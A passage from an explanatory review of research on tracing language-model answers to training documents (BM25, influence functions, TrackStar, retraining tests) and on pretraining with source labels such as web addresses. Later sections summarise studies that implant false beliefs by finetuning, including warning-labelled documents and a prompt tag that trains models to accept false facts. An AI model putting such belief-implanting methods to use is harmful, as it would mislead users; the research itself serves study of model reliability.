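Liu and colleagues warn that a match is neither a cause of the answer nor evidence for it. A phrase can match because many people use it. When more than ten documents match, the system picks ten at random. If 5,000 pages contain the same copied sentence, the original page has a 0.2% chance of appearing.

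Small changes in wording can hide a source from a tracing tool. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. In snippets of more than 15 tokens, the new names broke the match into short pieces that many programs share, and OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first.

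### Finding support for the claim

Retrieval methods score each document by its similarity to the question and answer. The standard method for comparing words is BM25, which dates from the 1990s:

score(q, d) = Σ idf(t) · f(t, d)(k + 1) / (f(t, d) + k(1 − b + b|d|/a))

The sum runs over the words t in the query q, and f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in document d. The weight idf(t) is larger for rarer words. The document's length is |d|, the average document length is a, and k and b are constants. With k = 1.2, ten mentions of "migraine" in a document of average length add less than twice as much to the score as one mention. The names in a claim therefore affect the score far more than repetition or common words do.

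Embedding methods compare texts by meaning. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. These methods can find a paraphrase that shares few words with the answer.

Neither method reliably distinguishes pages that support a claim from pages that oppose it. Pages that debunk the barley tea remedy and pages that promote it both contain "barley", "tea" and "migraine". Jia and colleagues used keywords to find pages about disputed medical claims, but needed a language model to label which side each page took. Retrieval also doesn't depend on the model under study, so BM25 would return the same pages for a model that had never trained on any of them.

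### Estimating what changed the model

An influence function estimates how an answer would change if one training example had more or less weight. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) review the method in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. Let z be a training example, q the query (a prompt together with the model's answer), θ the model's weights and L the loss. Training on n examples ideally finds the weights that minimise the average loss. Now give z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

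(1/n) Σ L(z_i, θ) + ε L(z, θ).

The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. At a minimum, the gradient of the quantity being minimised is zero. If the extra weight on z moves the minimum by a small amount Δ, the gradient of the average loss changes from zero to about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient itself changes from place to place. At the new minimum the two parts must cancel:

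HΔ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z).

H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. The loss on the query changes by about ∇L(q)ᵀΔ, the sum of each weight's change multiplied by its effect on that loss. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on q:

I(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A negative influence means that extra weight on z would lower the loss on q, so z makes the answer more probable, and a positive influence means the opposite. Removing z amounts to setting ε to −1/n, which changes the loss on q by about −I(z, q)/n. Many papers drop the minus sign so that helpful documents get high scores, so readers have to check which convention a ranking uses.

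Developers rarely train a language model all the way to a minimum, so H may have no usable inverse. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal of H or of a simpler matrix that replaces it. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), such fixes shift the result away from the effect of removing a document, which the formula should estimate.

### When many documents make the same claim

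A model with one weight, m, can illustrate the effect of copies. Its ten training documents are five copies of the number 1 and five copies of 0. If the loss for a document containing x is ½(x − m)², the average loss is lowest when m is the mean, 0.5. For a document containing 1, the gradient is m − x = −0.5, and the second derivative, H, is 1. Extra weight ε on that document therefore raises m by 0.5ε.

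| Documents removed | Influence predicts | Actual mean |
|---|---|---|
| One containing 1 | 0.45 | 0.444 |
| All five containing 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

The prediction is close for one document, but for all five, adding up the separate influences gives only half the true change. Exact calculations would not solve the problem. The true effects of removing each document alone add up to 0.278, far short of 0.5, because each removal leaves four other copies in the data.

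The gap widens with more copies. With 500 documents on each side, removing one lowers the mean from 0.5 to 0.4995, but removing all 500 still lowers it to 0. A widely copied claim therefore has no single responsible document, and every copy may get a negligible score even though the copies together determine the answer. Matlin and colleagues likewise caution that summed document scores do not equal the effect of a group. For a claim like the barley tea remedy, it is more useful to ask what the model would answer if the corpus had contained none of the pages that repeat it.

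### Approximations and their costs

For a model with 8 billion weights, H has 64 quintillion entries, far too many to store or invert. One algorithm that avoids this, LiSSA, approximates the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient in small steps without writing H out. Zhu and Cangelosi note that it often needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much compute as a gradient.

K-FAC instead treats each layer separately and approximates its part of H with two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its part of H has about 280 trillion entries. The two small matrices have about 17 million entries each. EK-FAC improves the approximation by measuring the size of the gradients along the main directions of these matrices, which takes another pass through the data.

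Each training document also needs its own gradient, which contains one number for every weight in the model. Storing billions of these gradients is impractical, and recomputing them for every new set of questions takes a lot of computation, so many studies search only a sample of the corpus. Gradient projection reduces the storage by multiplying each gradient by a random matrix to produce a much shorter list of numbers. Similar gradients usually remain similar after projection.

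*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) presents TrackStar, which combines several of these ideas. TrackStar divides each entry of a gradient by that entry's typical size, so that a few large entries do not dominate, and projects the result down to a list of 65,536 numbers. A further correction, which stands in for H⁻¹, reduces the weight of directions that all the queries share, such as those from the wording "is located in the following country". TrackStar then scales every list to the same length and scores a document by how closely its list points in the same direction as the query's.

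The researchers applied this method to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of C4, about 160 billion tokens. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. At the same rate, FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would need roughly 8 petabytes, and computing the gradients would require running the model forwards and backwards over the whole corpus.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which trains two copies of a model, one to make a given answer more probable and the other to make it less probable, and then looks for the training passages whose loss differs most between the two. This avoids computing a gradient for every passage, but it still requires running both copies over the corpus for each answer.

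Some methods track how the weights change during training instead of examining only the finished model. These usually assume a simpler training algorithm than developers now use. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) corrected this mismatch in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* For GPT-2, the rank correlation between estimated influence and the true effect of leaving an example out of one training step rose from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the corrected method reached only 0.28–0.67. In tests on small image classifiers, errors grew with the number of training steps remaining after the example was used. If the same holds in pretraining, influence will be hardest to estimate for pages used early in training.

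### Support and influence come apart

Chang and colleagues used 5,415 facts to compare TrackStar with BM25 and Gecko, an embedding model. Each query was an unfinished sentence with its correct ending, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". For each query, they took the ten highest-ranked passages in C4 and checked whether any supported the fact. They also gave the model one more training step on each retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct ending rose.

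| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in probability after one step |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that supported the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more effect on the model. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences known to state the fact raised its probability less than those TrackStar retrieved (0.52% against 0.90%).

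The training-step test probably favours TrackStar, because a gradient comparison approximates the effect of one small training step on a passage. The test also measures how a passage would affect the finished model, which may differ from how it affected the model during pretraining. In a similar test by Berdoz and colleagues on a small model trained on Wikipedia text, the passages BM25 retrieved affected the model far more than TrackStar's, which barely beat random passages. They used a version of TrackStar without the correction for shared wording and traced whole generated sentences instead of single facts.

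Many of the influential passages that did not support a fact were still related to it. For the claim that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, TrackStar's top passage was about Alemayehu Mariam, a professor in California. The model may have learned from such pages that the name is Ethiopian and guessed the capital. For the Munich Symphony Orchestra's country of origin, the top passage was about an orchestra in Amsterdam. Other results were noise, such as a podcast announcement returned for the claim that Cadillac began in Detroit.

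Chang and colleagues also looked for the sources of 1,592 wrong answers. TrackStar found a passage that supported the answer in 28.5% of cases, but many of those answers were correct alternatives, such as calling the comedian Ricky Gervais an actor. Far more of the retrieved passages matched only part of the claim, which suggests that the model was often guessing. A search for the web page that misled a model may therefore fail because no page made the false claim.

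The two kinds of attribution overlap more in better models. TrackStar's top passages supported the facts more often as models grew larger and were trained on more text. Even in the largest model, though, many influential passages did not state the fact.

### Why BM25 wins some tests and loses others

BM25 does well when the claim and its source share rare words, as they usually do when both name the same person or place. To weaken this overlap for *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as "Google" for "Microsoft", and trained models on the altered text. BM25 placed only 24% to 31% of the supporting documents in its top 50, depending on the model, while a method that compares gradient directions placed 49% to 63% there.

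On the largest model, a gradient method that also takes the size of the gradients into account found only 23%, fewer than BM25. Simply comparing the model's internal states worked about as well on that model as the best gradient method. Jiao and colleagues also tested how well the methods select training data and detect toxic text, and no method was best at every task.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed one feature of the training data at a time. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 50 invented functions, each of which returns one fixed value. When each function appeared in only one document, a gradient method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When each function appeared in 50 differently worded documents, fewer than a tenth of the right documents were in TRAK's top 50. For EK-FAC, the figure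 fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 still performed well because every function had a distinctive name.

The researchers traced much of the difficulty to two features of the scoring. The evidence in a document often lies in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole document buries it. The ordinary loss also gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts well:

∇L = (1 − p)∇L′

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, and L′ is an alternative loss, −log(p/(1 − p)). When p is 0.99, the ordinary gradient is only a hundredth as large as the gradient of L′. As a model learns a claim better, the signal from the documents it learned the claim from therefore gets weaker. Across six methods, using L′ and counting only the highest-scoring tokens added 35 to 72 percentage points to the share of correct documents found.

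A similar effect may explain why, in the C4 results, TrackStar found fewer supporting passages for facts with more than 10,000 mentions than for moderately common ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned the most common facts early, so their gradients had become small by the end of training. Popular claims may therefore be hard to trace both because each copy has little influence and because the finished model has little left to learn from any of them.

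Tests can also make retrieval look too easy. For *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) wrote 3,537 fake encyclopedia articles, trained nine models further on them and asked the models about the articles. They also wrote "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic and much of its wording but delete or change the facts that answer the questions. A good method should rank the article above its anti-document.

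Li and colleagues trained a small ranking program on examples of answers and their true sources, then tested it on other articles. It placed a true source in the top ten for 77.2% of plain questions, compared with 55.7% for the best of eleven retrieval methods, which did not include BM25. When they rephrased the questions indirectly, the figures fell to 17.7% and 12.0%. The program needs answers with known sources to learn from, which an ordinary web corpus does not provide. They also stress that a high rank does not prove that a document caused the answer.

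The choice of method can determine which training documents an answer is traced to. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods using seven finetuned models and five tasks. Methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately on how to rank the training data. Methods that use different kinds agreed little, and their level of agreement varied by task. An investigator who runs only one method could easily mistake its biases for facts about the model.

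### What retraining adds

The most direct test of influence is to remove documents, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. Sindlinger and colleagues did this with GPT-2-style models, training one on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mention only one of the two parts.

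Removing this text lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3% on 3,221 facts that the corpus supported. The first model answered correctly on just 261 facts that the second got wrong. Some supporting sentences may have escaped the filter, and the test gave the models a list of possible answers, which makes guessing easier. But the result suggests that a model can often reach a correct answer without the sentences that state it.

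The 261 facts were a fair test of influence methods because the removed text clearly mattered. At best, 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned both of its parts. With K-FAC, two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one part. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23," probably because scaling all gradients to the same length gives a lot of weight to a single name in a very short sentence.

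BM25 did worse than the influence methods in this test, partly because the researchers ranked each sentence by its score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one. For "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the shared words cancel out, so BM25 can only pick out sentences that contain "France". It improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by their scores for the right answer alone.

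Retraining can also show whether a better score identifies documents that matter more. Yu and colleagues used a benchmark from *TRAK* (2023), which finetunes a model on Wikipedia abstracts and tests it on facts that it gets right only after finetuning. Accuracy on these facts fell by 8% when they retrained without the documents that TRAK ranked highest, and by 40% when TRAK used the alternative loss. For EK-FAC, both of their changes together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. The improvements therefore extend beyond invented functions, but so far only to finetuning.

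Removing whole documents can be too crude. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Zachary Coalson and others that traced a small model's toxic output to its training data. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Suppressing particular groups of tokens during training instead cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level.

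The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed. Jiao and colleagues point out that even shortcuts for measuring the effect of individual documents require hundreds of training runs. Two runs on the same data can also produce slightly different models, and that difference can be larger than the effect of one page. Sindlinger and colleagues ran each setting only once, so they could not measure this variation. When many pages copy the same claim, removing them all together takes fewer runs than testing each page separately and should have a larger effect.

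### When the corpus is closed

Exact matching requires the training data, and influence methods also require the model's weights. The companies behind the most widely used chatbots publish neither. A company could still run a system like OLMoTrace on its own training data and show users the matches. Some developers are trying to build tracing into the model itself, for example by training it to name its sources. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a model designed to retrieve related training data for any output.

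Outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the phrase test and the open-model experiment that Waight and colleagues used for Chinese state media. For a new claim such as bixonimania, outsiders can compare models trained before and after it appeared. They can also search for the claim in an open corpus such as FineWeb, which is built from Common Crawl. Many companies probably use Common Crawl too, so a match suggests that the claim was available to them, though their filters may have removed it. An ordinary web search is the easiest check, but it finds pages that support the answer today, and the model may never have trained on them.

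Complete access to the corpus would still not guarantee finding where a claim began, because the corpus may hold only later copies. Influence scores can also miss the origin, because they estimate what would happen if one page were missing and all its copies remained. An original page can therefore score near zero even if the copies that taught the model the claim would not exist without it.

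## Training with source labels attached to documents

Tracing a trained model's answer to its source is difficult partly because the training text seldom shows where it came from. A developer can restore some of that information by attaching a label, such as a web address, to each document before training. This would improve the model's judgement only if next-token training taught it that documents with some labels are more reliable than others.

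### Learning trust from a record

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues, tests this with labels that had no prior meaning. The researchers collected facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string, or alias. They wrote definitions linking aliases to names and began each definition with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Definitions and questions were separate documents, so the model had to connect them itself. The researchers finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages. In the table, "mvkqtz" stands for the reliable tag and "rdwolp" for the unreliable one.

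| Stage | Definition | Questions in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "mvkqtz xyz Cleopatra" | Answers about xyz fit Cleopatra |
| 1 | "rdwolp abc Socrates" | Answers about abc do not fit Socrates |
| 2 | "mvkqtz bgn Darwin" | None |
| 2 | "rdwolp qwe Curie" | None |

In the first stage, each tag marked definitions for 1,000 people, and the training data included five questions about each person. The second stage used new people and no questions, so the model gained nothing by treating the tags differently. It also predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well. But when the researchers later asked about the new aliases, the model answered correctly more often for those with the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs, and larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias.

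The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. They then varied how often each tag appeared on correct definitions. When both tags were right half the time, the tag made no difference, and the effect grew as the gap in accuracy widened. At 95% accuracy for one tag and 5% for the other, the model absorbed the reliable tag's rare wrong definitions more readily than the unreliable tag's rare correct ones. It did so even though the training questions contradicted the wrong definitions and supported the correct ones. Models could therefore readily learn the occasional errors of a source that is usually accurate.

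The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with size. The researchers expected this, because a model can detect that an answer does not fit Socrates only if it has learned something about him. They also found the effect in three other model families. A small model trained from scratch on number puzzles showed a weak version, so the effect does not require pretraining on ordinary text.

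The tag's position also mattered. When the tag came at the end of the definition, the effect disappeared on direct questions about names and was weaker on the other questions. *Formality is Favored* reports a similar result from moving a newspaper's name to the end of a biography.

### Why a tag might change learning

The proposed explanation concerns the gradients of the loss. Let g_d be the gradient for a definition and g_q the gradient for a question about the same alias. A small training step on the definition changes the weights by −ηg_d, where η is the step size, and so changes the loss on the question by about

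−η g_d · g_q.

Learning the definition also improves the answer if the two gradients point in similar directions, but if they are at right angles, the model can learn to predict the definition without getting better at the question.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage makes the two gradients align better for definitions with the reliable tag. They measured the alignment on the second-stage definitions before the model had trained on them, and it was higher for those with the reliable tag.

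It is less clear why training would produce this alignment. One theory is that training in small batches favours weights at which the gradients from different batches agree. Consistent with this, the effect weakened as the researchers increased the batch size and practically vanished when they trained on all the data at once. But larger batches also made the models worse at every kind of question, so the experiment is inconclusive.

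*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers another reading, in which the model infers from the questions and answers which source is reliable. If so, the model probably does not make this inference when it answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained probes to detect, from the model's activations on a question, which tag had marked the definition. The probes failed with the usual word order. The tag seems to have affected how well the model learned the definition, without being stored in a form the model could retrieve later. A model might therefore learn more from good sources and still be unable to identify them.

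In the second stage, the researchers also included definitions with a tag that the model had never seen. On direct questions about names, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one, a result that remains unexplained. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag. The two-stage result leaves open the possibility that the model mainly learned to discount the unreliable source, and gave the reliable source no more weight than an unfamiliar one despite its perfect record.

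### Why institution names can still have little effect

These findings are compatible with Slocum and colleagues' result that adding or removing institution names in their synthetic documents had almost no effect. Each random tag was attached to a thousand definitions, and questions consistently confirmed or contradicted them, whereas the invented institutes had no track record.

A model could learn during pretraining how reliable a famous institution is, but probably only roughly. Anyone can write "Harvard researchers found" on a page, so the name appears beside both accurate and inaccurate claims. In the tag experiment, nobody could forge the reliable tag. A web address is more like that tag than a name in the text is, because it comes from the crawler rather than the page's author.

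In this experiment, however, calling a tag "reliable" meant only that the text it marked agreed with the answers elsewhere in the training data. If most of a corpus repeated the same error, a source that contradicted the error would look unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way, because they appear to support one another.

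### Finding useful facts among junk

A label can also influence which facts a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) continued the *Physics of Language Models* series, which included the experiments on invented biographies, by measuring how many bits of factual knowledge a model can hold. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 when each fact appeared 100 times.

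The researchers then made seven-eighths of the training tokens "junk", which was biographies of 100 million other invented people. Most of these people appeared at most once, so the model had practically no chance of learning about them. The researchers trained eight times as long so that each useful fact still appeared 100 times.

| Other training data | Appearances of each useful fact | Capacity for useful facts, relative to 100 appearances without junk |
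|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% |
| Junk | 100 | About 5% |
| Junk | 300 | About 33% |
| Junk | 600 | About 67% |
| Junk | 1,000 | About 77% |
| Junk, with a marker on useful biographies | 100 | About 50% |
| Junk, with a marker on useful biographies | 300 | About 100% |
| Biographies of only 1,000 people, repeated many times | 100 | 100% |

For a model with 100 million parameters, this means junk could cut the useful knowledge stored from roughly 100 million bits to 5 million. Adding a single special token to the start of each useful biography, without any explanation of what it meant, brought this back to about 50 million. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, and expect that a model given the domain name of every page would learn on its own which domains are rich in knowledge.

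The last row of the table helps explain what the marker does. Highly repetitive text caused no harm, presumably because the model could quickly learn about 1,000 people and then had little more to store. The damage came from a constant supply of new facts that were never repeated. The marker showed which facts would come up again.

The useful biographies in this experiment differed from the junk ones in how often they were repeated, not in how true they were. All the people were invented, so the junk biographies were no less accurate, and they did not contradict anything. A website that repeats the same false remedy on hundreds of pages would resemble the useful data, and a model that learned to prioritise the site's label might learn the remedy more efficiently.

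### Web addresses in real pretraining

Metadata conditioning applies the same idea to real web pages by placing information about a document beside its text during pretraining. The best-known method is MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown", which Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, introduced. For the first 90% of training, each document follows a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" and a blank line. The loss becomes

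L = −Σ log p(x_t | c, x_1…x_{t−1}),

where c is the label and the sum covers only the document's tokens. The model therefore uses the address to predict the page but does not learn to predict the address. For the last 10% of training, the documents have no labels. This "cooldown" matters because users do not normally put a web address before their questions. Without it, the average score on unlabelled test questions fell from 55.7% for ordinary pretraining to 50.3%.

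A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained with source labels on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. That was a third less data than the 240 billion tokens a model trained without labels needed to reach the same score. Labels also improved the average for models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters and for three different web corpora.

The gain was uneven, and the researchers trained each model only once. The score on OpenBookQA, a science test, rose by 5.2 points, which accounts for about half of the one-point rise in the average. The score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, rose by only 0.2 points, and three of the ten scores fell.

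Some developers have begun attaching source labels to pretraining documents. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a released model whose pretraining documents each begin with labels for content type, language, domain and source. At first, its developers also trained the model to predict these labels. Later they excluded the labels from the loss, assuming the model had already learned to use them.

### Which labels help

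Fan and colleagues tested the idea again with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and up to 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Their first study, *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, put the full web address before 90% of documents and mixed in the other 10%, unlabelled, throughout training. After 60 billion tokens, this model matched one trained without web addresses on 100 billion.

That result held only when each test question followed five worked examples. With the examples, after the full 100 billion tokens, the labelled model averaged 47.8% on nine tests, against 46.7% for the ordinary model. Without them, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. The researchers also failed to reproduce MeCo's gain. Their version of it scored no higher than ordinary pretraining, with or without examples. They suggest that differences in the corpus, model or testing software could explain this.

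Labels for quality, topic and format did not speed up training in that study, but they were coarse. Every page had a quality score of 3, 4 or 5, for example. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) tried finer labels in *Beyond URLs*, such as quality scores from 25 to 50 and free-form topic descriptions written by a language model. They also placed labels after the text, so that the model had to predict them as an extra task. The table gives average scores on the same nine tests with five worked examples.

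| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7% | 46.8% |
| Fine quality score | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Coarse quality score | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Fine topic and format | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| Coarse topic and format | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Five tokens with no content | 47.1% | Not tested |
| No label | 46.7% | – |

When labels were placed before the text, only fine-grained ones helped. The web address and the fine-grained quality score each saved about 40% of the training tokens, but combining them brought no lasting benefit. The most helpful labels placed after the text saved about 20%. Fine-grained quality scores worked less well there than coarse ones, perhaps because training focused too much on predicting the exact score.

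The differences are about one percentage point at most, so they are better evidence of a gain in efficiency than of a transformed model. Not all of the gain comes from identifying the publisher. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues split the address into parts and found that the domain alone, such as "en.wikipedia.org", raised the average to 47.2%, about half the gain from the full address. The rest of an address often briefly summarizes the page, so the model can copy words from it when predicting the text.

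The five contentless tokens produced some improvement even though they were the same for every document and so carried no information about the source. The model's attention to them varied with document quality, so it may have used them to keep track of something it had inferred from the text itself.

*MAPLE* (2026) adds the web address, country and continent to news articles, because the right answer to a question can depend on where the reader lives. Including this information during pretraining gave a modest but consistent benefit beyond supplying it in the prompt, and the web address probably provided most of the useful information. Publication dates could help in the same way with a question such as "Who is the president?" But the competing answers in these cases are all valid somewhere or at some time, and a label that helps a model choose between them does not necessarily help it reject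 a false one.

### When labels make a model worse

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) explain why prompt length might matter. They trained models on strings of symbols generated by artificial grammars. Each grammar involved five choices, each between two sets of rules, so there were 32 possible grammars. Half of the training strings had labels, which revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices.

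The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a string, with no label, and checked whether it could complete the string grammatically.

| Choices revealed in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

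Detailed labels severely hurt performance with five-symbol prompts but often helped slightly with longer ones. Average next-token loss on unlabelled text was nearly the same across models, so a developer tracking only that loss would have missed the problem.

Higuchi and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the prediction into two parts. For a prompt x, a continuation y and a label j,

p(y | x) = Σ_j p(j | x) p(y | x, j).

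To continue an unlabelled string, the model has to infer which grammar it came from, p(j | x), and then continue in that grammar, p(y | x, j). Labels make the second part easier to learn but give the model less practice at the first. A long prompt contains enough clues to make up for this, but a short one may not. Probes supported this explanation. From short prompts, models trained with three or five labels identified the grammar no better than chance, while the model trained without labels did considerably better.

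Web text is messier than the 32 grammars, and tests on real text have shown no effect as severe. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, labels merely stopped helping when the prompt contained no worked examples. Still, many people ask chatbots short questions, and a question such as "Does barley tea help migraines?" gives little indication of what kind of website the answer should resemble.

### Faster learning and better judgement

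The same formula shows why a model can know exactly what each source claims and still give the wrong answer. Suppose a labelled corpus has two kinds of site. Remedy blogs say that barley tea shortens migraines on 95% of the relevant pages, and a medical reference site says so on 2%. A model can learn both figures perfectly. If 80% of the pages that resemble the user's question are blogs, it will endorse the remedy with a probability of

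0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.76.

A model trained without labels that matched the frequencies in the corpus would give the same answer. With labels, the model learns what each site is likely to publish, so it predicts an unreliable site's false claims more accurately. Nothing in the loss trains it to answer like the more accurate site.

A developer could supply that direction by putting the reference site's address before every question, which would lower the probability to 2%. Gao and colleagues found that such addresses affect answers. On a test of common-sense questions, their model scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. When prompted with only Wikipedia's address, the model also produced much less toxic text.

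Gao and colleagues also invented addresses to suit each test, such as "factquizmaster.com", which raised the average score from 56.7% to 57.2%. Since the invented sites had no history, the model must have responded to the words in their addresses. In that respect, an address can work like an asserted credential, and a publisher of bad information could register a domain that sounds just as trustworthy.

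Another of Gao and colleagues' experiments tested whether the meaning of a web address matters or only the way it groups pages. They replaced each domain with a random string, so that all pages from one site still shared a label but the label had no meaning. The average score was again 56.7%. The researchers consider two explanations possible. The model may have learned which groups were useful, as it learned about the random tags, or it may have found the text easier to organise once it knew which pages belonged together. Under the second explanation, the model would learn faster without learning anything about which sites are reliable.

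Labelled pretraining seems to help a model tell sources apart, which is one of the three abilities that make up source-awareness. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues trained probes to identify which of 13 writers had written a *Guardian* article. The probes were more accurate on models pretrained with web addresses than on an ordinary model. Probes on the models trained with addresses also better predicted a page's quality score, but that score measures educational value, not accuracy.

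Of these pretraining studies, MeCo comes closest to measuring false beliefs, through its result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Labels raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%. An ordinary model trained on 50% more data scored 37.8%, as did one trained on more selective data, so most of the improvement could come from better learning in general. TruthfulQA also doesn't record where a misconception came from, so it cannot show whether the model had become more sceptical of particular sites.

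### When the label is a warning

*Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct reason for doubt. It extended the earlier experiments in which documents carried warnings that they were false. The researchers invented six claims, for example that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and finetuned Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on documents about each one. They then measured belief with 50 questions per claim, some of which tested whether the model was merely repeating the text.

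| Documents used for finetuning | Average belief |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Documents that present the claim as true | 92.4% |
| The same documents with detailed warnings before and after | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings that also give the true version | 39.9% |
| Documents that deny the claim in the sentence itself | 0% and 7% (two claims tested) |

When the researchers put the documents with warnings in the prompt instead of finetuning on them, the model believed the claims only 15.3% of the time. It could evidently understand the warnings, but finetuning taught it the claims anyway. According to the summary of *Negation Neglect* on the forum LessWrong, milder qualifications also failed to prevent this. In a smaller Qwen model, belief rose from 12.0% to over 97% even when the finetuning documents called the claims fictional or gave them a 3% chance of being true.

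According to Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* (2026), models still believed false claims when the documents appeared to come from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. Such documents are similar to ones labeled with an unreliable domain, so a model may learn a claim even when an unreliable source is named beside it.

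This result is compatible with the one from random tags. In the tag experiment, other documents contradicted the claims marked with the unreliable tag about a thousand times, but in the warning experiment, nothing in the finetuning data showed the model that claims with such warnings are wrong. One of the researchers suggests in the LessWrong discussion that models have not seen enough documents of this kind to learn how to use the warnings. The team tried to teach models to use them on a small scale, with mixed or negative results.

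Real pretraining data contains many more contradictions than the data used to finetune a model on one claim. Commenters on LessWrong point out that models treat Harry Potter as fictional, although the books don't repeatedly label him that way. The researchers reply that many other pages describe him as a character in a book. They also mention rough early tests in which a model sometimes repeated a retracted scientific paper's findings when asked about the subject, even though it identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper itself. Copies of the paper without the retraction notice in the training data could explain this, so the result is only suggestive.

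Training can also make models trust a label they shouldn't. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes models finetuned on documents preceded by a tag containing facts. The models learned to accept false facts placed in such a tag. After two rebuttals, they still held the false fact in 47% to 55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. A measure of the model's internal state clearly separated false facts from true ones before this training but barely did so afterwards. The measure may have stopped working on the finetuned model, but the conversations also suggest that the model believed the false facts.

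### The missing test

No one appears to have published a study that pretrained a model with source labels and then measured its belief in false claims from unreliable domains. To test this, researchers could invent domains that differ in accuracy on one set of facts and contradict each other on another. They would assign the domain names at random, keep the number and style of pages equal across domains, and question the model without showing a label. If a model trained with labels believed the more accurate domains more often than a model trained without labels did, it would have learned to use the domains' past accuracy.

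The experiment would also need a case in which the inaccurate domains outnumber the accurate ones and support one another. Otherwise, a model that simply favours widely shared claims would pass. In this case, the model could learn that the accurate domains are reliable only if the corpus contained other evidence of the truth, such as measurements or problems whose answers the model can work out.

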